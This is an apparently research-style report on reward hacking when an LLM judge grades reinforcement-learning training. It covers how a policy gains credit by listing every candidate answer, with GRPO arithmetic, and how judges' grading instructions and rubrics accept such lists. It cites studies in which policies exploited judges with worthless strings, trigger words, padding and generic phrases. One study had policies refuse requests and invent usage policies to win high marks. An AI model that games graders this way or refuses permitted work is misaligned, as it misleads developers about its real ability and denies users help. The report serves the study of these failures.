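# Reward hacking under an LLM judge: listing every possible answer, and coherence penalties as a counter

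## How a language model supplies the reward in training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a score, called the reward, and using an algorithm to adjust the system so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, largely to improve reasoning in fields such as mathematics, programming and medicine. In some of these fields, a short program can check an answer and supply the reward, while in others a second language model supplies it by grading the answer. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades is the judge.

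Judges make mistakes, and a policy that trains against a judge for long enough may drift towards whatever it wrongly accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking when the reward rises but the policy gets no better at the task the reward is meant to measure. One form, called listing, needs only ordinary prose. A policy that cannot tell which of several answers is right can name all of them, and it receives the reward if the judge accepts the reply. Few experiments have tested listing directly, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related exploits of the same kind of judge.

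### One training step

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reduce the procedure to a loop of sampling responses to a prompt, scoring them, and adjusting the model's parameters to favour those that scored well.

Suppose a question describes a pump that has started to vibrate and asks for the cause. Five causes fit, and the policy gives them these probabilities: a worn bearing 0.40, a misaligned shaft 0.25, loose mounting bolts 0.15, a damaged impeller 0.12 and a faulty speed controller 0.08. Assume these probabilities are accurate, so that a cause given 0.40 is the true one in 40 percent of such cases. Here the mechanic found a misaligned shaft, so that is the reference answer, the known correct answer. The judge has it for comparison, but the policy never sees it.

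The policy now answers the question several times, with some randomness, and each answer is called a rollout. If there are eight rollouts and each picks one cause in proportion to the probabilities, a typical group has three for the bearing, two for the shaft and one for each of the other causes. The judge compares each rollout with the reference answer. Two pass and earn a reward of 1, and the other six fail and earn 0.

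What drives the update is how each rollout did against the others. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, the advantage is

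$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the pump group, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the two accepted rollouts therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the six rejected ones has −0.58. The update makes the accepted rollouts more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Clipping limits how far one step can go, and many set-ups add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

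Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If the true cause had been the damaged impeller, only one rollout would have passed, with an advantage of +2.65. On an easy question where six of eight pass, each success gets +0.58. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which makes these figures slightly smaller. If all eight pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question.

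The same arithmetic applies when the judge is wrong. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on either a hard or an easy pool of mathematics problems, with answers sampled in groups of eight and a judge as the only source of reward. Before training, the policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight tries and the easy ones five to seven times. A wrongly accepted answer earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Across twelve pairs of runs that differed only in the pool, the policy learned to exploit the judge on the hard pool alone in seven pairs and on the easy pool in none.

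The basic form of GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. If a reply contains a page of good reasoning followed by a list of five causes, and the judge accepts it, training reinforces both the reasoning and the list.

When the reward is all or nothing, as with a verdict of right or wrong, training can only strengthen behaviour the policy already produces occasionally. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for reciting one film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned to recite it after about forty steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never did. They also found that models can learn behaviour they almost never showed at the start if the reward also gives credit for getting closer to the target.

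### Why the grader is often a language model

Training for the first model described in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That is more than five million graded answers, too many for people to read. DeepSeek used programs to grade answers in mathematics, code and logic. It avoided neural reward models for those tasks because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training.

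Programs, by contrast, seldom accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, one of them accepted only 47 percent of correct answers.

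The rejected answers often differ only trivially from the reference. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a physics question whose reference answer is 4.9 J. The policy answered 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity in other units. A rule-based checker marked it wrong, and a model-based one marked it right. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which the reference answer is a list of ten integers. The policy gave all ten, split between two boxes. Two of three rule-based checkers rejected the reply, while OpenAI's o3 model accepted it. A judge has to distinguish a case like this, where the correct answer is a list, from listing as this report uses the term, which means naming rival candidates for a question that has one answer.

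In Huang and colleagues' experiments, using a model to judge the answers that a program rejected raised the trained policy's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based judge matters most when the training answers are hard to verify. For many other requests, such as medical advice or a short story, a program has nothing to match the response against.

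### Three kinds of judge

The first kind compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. Ma and colleagues trained a small model to do this. It receives the question, the reference and the short final answer extracted from the rollout, writes out its reasoning, and ends with true or false. Other judges of this kind use more than two grades. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the grading instructions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In training, a correct reply earns a reward of 1 and the other two grades earn 0, so guessing never lowers the policy's reward.

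A rubric judge checks a reply against a list of criteria written for that question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues add up the weights of the desirable criteria the reply meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then divide by the total weight to get a reward between 0 and 1. Rubric judges also make mistakes, and in their medical and science runs a weak judge credited more and more criteria that three stronger models all rejected.

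The third kind of judge reads the request and the reply and gives an overall mark, without a reference or a rubric. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used marks from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each. A larger model marked the same policies independently. With judges that gave a mark straight away, the training reward kept rising while the larger model's marks began to fall. Judges that reasoned first produced policies that the larger model rated highly, because the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate.

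Listing is mainly a problem for the first kind of judge and for rubrics with a criterion such as "names the misaligned shaft". In both cases, the score depends on whether the reply contains a particular answer, and a list can contain it.

### Correctness credit and false positives

Correctness credit is the part of the reward that a rollout gets when the judge marks its answer correct. Every other part of the reward is an auxiliary term. Ma and colleagues, for instance, give 1 for an answer that passes, subtract up to 0.5 as the answer's length departs from the reference's, and give −0.5 when they cannot extract a final answer. A format term rewards or enforces a fixed layout, such as a single marked final answer. A coherence term scores whether an answer is readable and consistent with itself and with the reasoning before it. DeepSeek trained the second model in *DeepSeek-R1* with a very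 simple related term, the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the intended language, because the first model had mixed English and Chinese.

A false positive is a wrong or uncommitted answer that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues measured how often this happens by submitting fourteen fixed, worthless strings as answers to 471 mathematics problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63 percent of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 percent. Another accepted each string on at most 0.4 percent. High accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect a judge from being exploited. The judge that accepted the brace was more accurate on the policy's own answers than the model it was fine-tuned from (0.979 against 0.933), but policies exploited it in more runs than they did the original model.

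A judge's false positives turn into reward hacking only when the policy starts producing more of the answers that trigger them. To detect this, Huang and colleagues also scored the rollouts with GPT-4o and looked for the point where the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's. How soon this happens depends partly on how often the policy produces the faulty pattern at the start of training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained policy produced the faulty patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no run went wrong until they planted the patterns by fine-tuning. Language models often list possibilities in ordinary prose, so listing probably starts from a much higher rate, though this is a guess.

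### Four kinds of uncommitted answer

A committed reply to the pump question picks one cause: "The vibration comes from a worn bearing." This reply has a 0.40 chance of being right, and in the example above it is wrong. A model can avoid the risk of being wrong in several ways, which should be treated differently.

Listing means giving several or all of the candidates as the answer. In the pump case, a response that lists all five concludes, "The vibration comes from the worn bearing, the misaligned shaft, the loose mounting bolts, the damaged impeller and the faulty speed controller." This conclusion contains the true cause and four false ones, and the judge has to return a single verdict on the whole.

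A vague answer is a single claim broad enough to be true in many different cases, such as "The vibration comes from a fault in the pump's drive system or its fittings." A mechanic learns almost nothing from it, although nobody could call it false.

Non-commitment is a long reply that never gives an answer, such as "Vibration in pumps has many sources, and a sound diagnosis must weigh the service history, the operating load and the condition of each component." A judge with a reference answer should give such a reply no reward, but a reward that measures something else can encourage it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a reward for how legal its responses looked. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90 percent to 11 percent, and accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7 percent. On the roughly 35 questions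 where the model still gave a definite answer, it was right slightly more often than before, so it had probably not lost the ability to answer.

An honest statement of uncertainty reports how sure the policy is, such as "Most likely a worn bearing, at about 40 percent, with a misaligned shaft next at 25." This reply may also mention all five causes, as the list does, but it names one as the most likely. If the cause was the misaligned shaft, the reply's best answer was wrong.

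When the policy has no good candidate answer, the honest response may be "I don't know", but a judge cannot tell from the wording alone whether that is true. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with that judge then abstained on 98 percent of new questions of that type. When "I don't know" was blocked, the model answered 94 percent of them correctly.

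## Why listing every answer earns more than choosing one

In the pump example, the policy's best single guess is right 40 percent of the time, while a list of all five causes always contains the true one. Whether the list earns more depends on how often the judge accepts lists.

### The expected credit of a list

Suppose the policy ranks its candidates from most to least likely and names the first *k*. Let S(k) be the probability that the truth is among them, which is the sum of their probabilities. Let a(k) be the probability that the judge accepts a list of *k* answers when it contains the truth, and assume that the judge rejects any list that leaves the truth out. The expected correctness credit is

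$$C(k) = a(k)\,S(k)$$

A correct single answer always passes, so a(1) = 1, and C(1) = 0.40. If the judge also accepts any list that contains the truth, the credit rises with each cause named, from 0.40 to 0.65, 0.80, 0.92 and finally 1.00. Listing every cause therefore gives the policy 2.5 times the reward of naming one, without any improvement in its ability to diagnose pumps.

Most judges are probably less tolerant of long lists. The table applies invented acceptance rates, which fall from 1 to 0.4, to the pump question, to a harder question with five equally likely causes, and to an easier one where the first cause has a probability of 0.90 and the other four share the rest equally. The results are calculated from these rates and probabilities.

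| Causes named | Judge's acceptance | Credit, pump question | Credit, harder question | Credit, easier question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On the pump question, two or three answers are best. Adding one more answer, with probability $p_{k+1}$, raises the expected credit when

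$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{S(k+1)} > 1 - \frac{a(k+1)}{a(k)}$$

The left side is the new answer's share of the longer list's total probability. The right side is the fraction of the judge's acceptance that the policy loses by adding that answer. For the second pump cause, the share is 38 percent and the loss is 20 percent, so adding it raises the expected reward. For the third, both are 19 percent, so lists of two and three answers have the same expected reward. For the fourth, the share is 13 percent and the loss is 23 percent, so adding it lowers the expected reward.

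Listing every answer gains more on harder questions because the best single guess is less likely to be right. A complete list always contains the correct answer, so it earns more than the best guess whenever the judge accepts such lists more often than that guess is right. For listing to earn more, the judge would have to accept complete lists more than 90 percent of the time on the easier question, 40 percent on the pump question and 20 percent on the harder one. Listing can therefore still earn more on hard questions when the judge rejects lists often enough to make guessing better on easy ones.

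Designers can change this calculation by penalizing extra answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives a list of diagnoses a higher reward when the list is shorter and the correct diagnosis comes earlier. Without such a penalty, only a(k) discourages listing.

### How GRPO reinforces a list

Training can favor listing every answer without the policy reasoning about why it earns more, because rewards are compared within each group of rollouts. Suppose the judge accepts any list containing the true cause, and a group has eight rollouts on the pump question. Three name only the bearing, two only the shaft, one only the bolts and one only the impeller. The eighth lists all five possible causes.

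If the true cause is the faulty speed controller, only the list passes. Its advantage is about +2.65, as for any lone success in a group of eight, and each of the other rollouts gets −0.38. If the true cause is the bearing, the list and the three rollouts that name the bearing all pass, and each gets +1.00. Averaged over the five causes, weighted by probability, the list's advantage is +1.40. A rollout that names the bearing averages +0.02 and every other single answer averages below zero, so the list gets almost all of the positive average advantage.

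Now suppose that seven of the eight rollouts list every possible cause and one still names only the bearing. If the bearing is the true cause, all eight pass and every advantage is zero. If it is not, the rollout that names it gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Naming only the bearing can therefore tie with listing but never beat it, and its average advantage is −1.59.

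Once all eight rollouts list and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero, so the correctness credit cannot pull the policy back to committed answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic grading, that one variant of GRPO filters out such groups. A stricter judge may not help much at this stage. If it accepts lists on some questions and rejects them on others, all eight rollouts on each question pass or fail together, and the advantages are still zero. The update would have something better to reinforce only if the policy occasionally committed to an answer and was right.

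These figures also come from arithmetic, but training runs have produced a similar result in a different way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and altered a perfect checker so that it also accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost every rollout earned the reward. The models' true accuracy stopped improving well below the level they reached with the unaltered checker.

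### Listing in training runs without a judge

Two projects that used rule-based rewards to train models to answer questions with a search engine report something close to listing. In preliminary experiments for *ZeroSearch* (2025), the policy wrote excessively long answers to raise its chance of including the correct one. The paper calls the reward exact match, but a strict exact match would reject a long answer, so the actual rule was presumably looser.

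*MaskSearch* (2025) first used a reward for the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply. This is the case a(k) = 1, since extra words did not lower the reward, and the policy filled its answers with irrelevant material. A penalty made the answers considerably shorter, but the policy then used the remaining space to list candidate answers. A model-based reward worked better, improving results by 34.71 and 19.48 over the two earlier rewards, presumably because the language model rejected most of the padded answers. The incentive to list answers comes from a grader accepting lists, whether or not that grader is a language model.

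Gupta and Joshi describe a related shortcut in inductive logic, where a model should infer a rule from labelled examples but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Trained models wrote out each example's label without finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. Here too, the models enumerated instead of producing an answer they found hard, though they were not hedging between rival answers as in the listing discussed in this report.

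### Why a rising reward does not reveal the problem

The switch to listing looks like progress to a developer watching the run because the average reward rises. With a judge that accepts lists, a policy that always names the bearing earns an average reward of 0.40, while one that lists every possible cause in 80 percent of rollouts and names the bearing in the rest earns 0.88. However, the share of replies that commit to the right cause falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

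Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this situation in general. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on the verdicts of an automatic check.) They assume that the check never changes and never rejects a correct reply. Training then maximises *p*, the probability that a reply passes, and *p* is the same whether the passing replies are correct or not. Let *q* be the share of passing replies that are wrong, and let a dot mark a rate of change. Reward rises while correctness falls at some stage of training exactly when, at some moment,

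$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the passing replies are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because more replies pass.

They trace the growth of *q* to two pressures. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted replies, so the push towards them strengthens as they become more common. Second, the same parameters produce every reply, so an update that favours correct replies over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, though it can also work against them. Such updates seem likely to favour listing, since learning to mention the relevant causes should make both a correct diagnosis and a list of diagnoses more probable, but nobody has measured this effect for lists.

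The outcome can depend on how common the errors are at the start. Moya and colleagues varied the initial value of *q* in a simulation with a simple one-step learner. When 10 percent of accepted replies were initially wrong, reward and correctness both rose. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

They also prove that the errors cannot be detected from the training record alone. If the same judge gives the same verdicts, the questions, replies, verdicts and gradients can have the same distribution in a case where every accepted reply is correct and in one where some are wrong. A monitor restricted to this record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and more training data from the same judge does not help. Lists are still easy to recognise in the text, but someone has to supply the rule that a list counts as wrong, because the judge's verdicts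 do not contain that information.

In their test with a language model, the model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and a reply passed if its last two digits were correct. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of 30 percent correct replies, 30 percent wrong replies that passed and 40 percent replies that failed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4 percent of its replies to test prompts passed, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

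Moya and colleagues reversed the result by using outside information. They audited accepted replies for true correctness and added a correction to each update that made the errors they found less probable. They removed the part of the correction that would have changed the pass rate, so that probability taken from accepted errors went to correct replies. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted reply and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. The check was a fixed rule and the researchers had taught the model the exploit beforehand, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often training an ordinary policy against an LLM judge would lead to the same outcome.

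### Which false positives a policy learns

A judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the researchers inverted the reward on 40 percent of the questions. The model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. The dangerous mistakes are the ones the policy can trigger. It cannot trigger random mistakes, so they mostly slow learning down.

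Egashira and colleagues planted such triggers by making their checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With a sound checker, one model reached 85.6 percent accuracy. When the trigger was a polite opener, the model added it but otherwise calculated much as before, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the trigger was the name of a programming language, the model began to write code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. Further runs with short phrases as triggers suggested that the outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and how well the answers containing it did under the true checker. Among phrases that went with bad answers, common ones led to collapse and rare ones mostly faded away.

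If a list counts as wrong, then listing belongs with the bad answers, and its starting frequency becomes the important unknown.

Lyu and colleagues turned the same idea into a prediction for real judges. For each of their fourteen worthless patterns, they calculated the expected number of times it would earn a reward per training step, which they call exposure. They multiplied the number of rollouts in a step by how often the untrained policy produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. They did 36 main training runs with seven judges, after planting the patterns at different rates in all but three runs. The policy learned an exploit in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one it learned had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first exploit correctly in six of those runs, and the policy's production rate alone in two.

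Because most of those runs started from policies with all fourteen patterns planted, six other runs started with only two, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In all six, the winner was the pattern with the larger product of production rate and acceptance rate.

Exploits took time to develop. In the main runs, the winning pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time Lyu and colleagues counted it as exploited, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step reached that point. This may be why reward hacking can appear late in a run that has looked healthy. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores only after about 450 iterations.

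Listing would easily exceed the 1.92 mark. With the 256 rollouts per step that Lyu and colleagues used, if a policy lists in 2 percent of its rollouts and the judge accepts half of those lists, the exposure is 2.56. The mark may be different for listing, however, because it comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and none of the fourteen patterns was a list of candidates.

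Even with exposure, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the average reply in its group. In one run, the judge accepted 30 percent of replies with the pattern that Lyu and colleagues expected to win. It was already accepting 26 percent of all replies, and the pattern did not spread. In the pump example, listing meets the condition early on. A policy that samples causes in proportion to their probabilities is right only about 27 percent of the time, since it often picks an unlikely one. A complete list that the judge accepts 40 percent of the time beats that average. The complete list loses this advantage if the policy learns to name the bearing every time, which also earns 0.40. The lists of two or three causes in the table would still have an advantage.

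Blocking one exploit also left the judge open to others. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule rejecting the pattern that had become dominant. In both, another pattern took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

### Whether listing spreads from one question to the next

The policy can use the fourteen patterns on any question, just as it can with listing. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this matters. They trained a very small model, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. For every question, the checker accepted the correct product and one particular wrong number. In some runs each question had its own wrong number, in others groups of questions shared one, and in the most extreme case all 64 questions shared the same one. The checker's error rate was the same in every run.

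Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted probability was on the wrong number. After GRPO with groups of eight, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each question had its own wrong number and rose by 66 points when all the questions shared one. The share began to rise instead of fall when the same wrong number was accepted for about 27 percent of the questions.

This happens because all the questions share the model's parameters. When the model gives a certain wrong number on a question where it is accepted, the update makes that number more probable on other questions too. When the number is rejected, the update makes it less probable on every question. The increases can outweigh the decreases if the error is accepted on most questions, but not if it is accepted on only a few. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, with no shared parameters,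 the effect of universality disappeared.

More widely accepted errors did better than narrowly accepted ones in nearly all the settings tested, but whether they grew in absolute terms depended on the size of the training steps. With a different training method that computed the gradients exactly, the average share at full universality was only slightly higher after training than before, and in the median run it fell. A larger learning rate then produced a rise of 60 points.

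Li and colleagues also examined the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, the only part of training that could still change the policy when every rollout in a group lists. The penalty pulls the model back towards its original mix of correct and wrong accepted answers. When each question had its own wrong number, a strong penalty cancelled the decline in errors, and accuracy dropped from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. At best, such a penalty could return listing to its rate before training.

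Which of a checker's errors a developer fixes can matter more than how many. In a further experiment, the checker accepted two wrong numbers per question, one that was the same for every question and one that was not. The model's accuracy was 98.7 percent when the checker stopped accepting the shared number, but 90.9 percent when it stopped accepting the others instead, although both changes fixed the same number of errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

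A judge that wrongly accepts a list of answers on one question will probably accept one on many others, because the template "The cause is A, B, C, D or E" works for pumps, diseases and historical dates. Generic replies have taken over a language model before. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained against a judge with 72 billion parameters degenerated into short phrases that could open a reply to any question but didn't answer it. Gupta and Joshi report that 94 percent of its outputs ended up as the same phrase.

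The claim that listing spreads in this way is still an inference. In the multiplication experiment, the shared error was the same string each time, whereas lists on different subjects share only their form. Li and colleagues argue that spread depends on whether the model produces the replies by the same internal process, which would favour the spread of listing, but they did not test this. A list also has to contain the correct answer. When the policy cannot generate it, the judge will reject the list, and those rejections make listing less frequent on all other questions. Settling the matter would require measuring how many questions a given judge accepts lists on, how often the untrained policy writes them, and whether rewarding lists on one set of questions makes them more frequent on another.

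## Why judges give credit to lists and vague answers

How often a judge accepts lists depends partly on what it is instructed to check. In the pump example, the reply lists all five possible causes, and the reference answer is the misaligned shaft. If the judge must decide whether the reply contains the reference answer, the correct verdict is yes. If it must decide whether the reply gives the same information as the reference, the correct verdict is no, because a mechanic who reads the list still does not know which part to repair. If it must check that the reply contains nothing false, the verdict can depend on one word, because a reply that attributes the problem to the bearing, the shaft, the bolts, the impeller and the controller makes four false claims, but none if "and" is changed to "or".

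Vague answers pass a judge that checks only for errors, because they contain none. To reject them, the judge must also require the reply to be as specific as the reference.

A judge may give credit to a list because its instructions are loose and it applies them correctly, or because they are strict and it applies them badly. A developer can fix the first problem by rewriting the instructions, but the second requires a more reliable judge.

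### How published grading instructions treat several answers

Other projects have reused SimpleQA's grading instructions, which come from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if it hedges, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. In the paper's example, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst and adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk scored too.

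This rule catches lists joined by "and", but none of the examples printed with the definitions uses "or". A judge that applies the rule literally could accept "van Dijk or Weghorst" as containing the reference without contradicting it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. This suggests that the grader works well on ordinary replies, but it does not show how the grader would handle a policy that had learned to list possible answers.

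Small differences in the grader's wording can determine whether a list passes. The version in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) permits hedging and guessing if the reply includes the full reference and nothing incorrect or contradictory. An "or" list meets those conditions if they are read literally. The version in *Cortex* (2026) is stricter. A correct reply must give the same information as the reference, so an "or" list fails because it gives less. A reply that adds a false claim is incorrect, so the other kind of list fails too.

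*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test with 1,000 questions, counts a reply that mentions several candidates as not attempted unless it commits to one of them. This rule covers lists however the policy joins the items, and it still lets the policy discuss alternatives before choosing.

Haas and colleagues revised the instructions after looking for replies that the original grader judged inconsistently. They graded each reply ten times with high randomness and read the replies whose verdicts varied most. One recurring pattern was a correct answer with extra information attached, so additional content can make a verdict unstable even when the answer is right. Another was hedging. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that it was a very long time but that the series gave no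 exact number. The reference answer was seven, and the grader's verdicts varied on whether the reply counted as an attempt.

Other projects handle borderline cases differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for when the grader cannot tell whether the reply and the reference agree, and averages three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) is more lenient about vagueness. Its grading prompt's "Correct Vagueness" clause seems to allow a broader answer if it still answers the question accurately and introduces no errors. The same prompt rejects answers that are not specific enough, so the judge has to decide how broad an answer can be.

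A list of candidate answers can also get through answer extraction, a step developers add to make grading cleaner. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, uses a model to extract the final answer before comparing it with the reference. If the reply has several answers, the extraction prompt tells the model to separate them with commas. This is probably meant for questions with several parts, because the model taking the test is told to put all the sub-answers in one box. But extraction would also keep a list of rival answers to a single question, and the comparison step would have to reject it.

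Most of these instructions are meant for evaluating finished models, where "incorrect" and "not attempted" mean different things. If a training run gives both grades a reward of 0, the distinction has no effect on training, and listing can earn reward only if the judge sometimes grades a list as correct.

### When the judge misapplies a strict instruction

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges misapply rubrics and how a policy responds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy four times, on medical or science questions, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies against the same rubrics but did not affect training. On the untrained policy's replies, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92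 percent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and calculated what share of that new credit, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share with the weak judge in medicine also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

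Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. The panel is not perfect, however. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts, the strong judge did about as well as the panel members, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may reflect disagreement rather than error. They also trained each combination only once.

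GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. In 33 percent of cases, the criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit to a reply that met only one. The judge did this despite a clear instruction in the grading prompt to answer "true" only if the reply met every part, so it could also fail to follow an instruction against lists.

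Two other types of error help explain why judges give credit to vague answers. In 18 percent of cases, the judge inferred a claim that the reply never made, and in 21 percent it checked only that the reply was on the right topic. A judge that makes these mistakes could read "a fault in the drive system" and credit the policy with naming the shaft. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same, which suggests that a better judge makes these mistakes less often but can still make all of them.

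### When the judge is right and the rubric still rewards the list

If an answer lists five possible causes and one of them is the misaligned shaft, the judge is correct to pass it on the criterion "names the misaligned shaft". Only a separate criterion can penalize the four wrong causes.

Suppose a rubric for the pump question puts 90 percent of its weight on naming the true cause and 10 percent on not blaming any working part. A reply that asserts all five causes always scores 0.90. A reply that names only the bearing scores 1 when the bearing is at fault and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.40. Naming only the bearing would score higher on average only if the criterion about working parts had more than 60 percent of the weight.

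The 90 percent in this invented rubric is close to what Mahmoud and colleagues found in real ones. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Criteria that require a list, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", alone made up 17.9 percent of the weight. Only 8.6 percent depended on the absence of errors or other undesirable content. Rubric writers can easily write down what a good answer should mention, but they can't anticipate every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

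Even with a fairly reliable judge, training against such rubrics can produce replies that are usually preferred only when graders see the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the three panel models compared replies from the trained and untrained policies. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when they didn't. They also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and only completeness improved.

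| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over the same run, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the policy met more presence criteria on a question, its replies tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. The policy seems to have gained credit mainly by writing more, which also added errors.

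These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether more criteria against bad content would have prevented the decline. This behavior is also not quite listing, because a good medical reply can contain many facts, and the extra material need not consist of rival answers to one question. But the incentive is the same, since the policy gains from each additional mention and loses little when the mention is unhelpful.

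### Judges with a known preference

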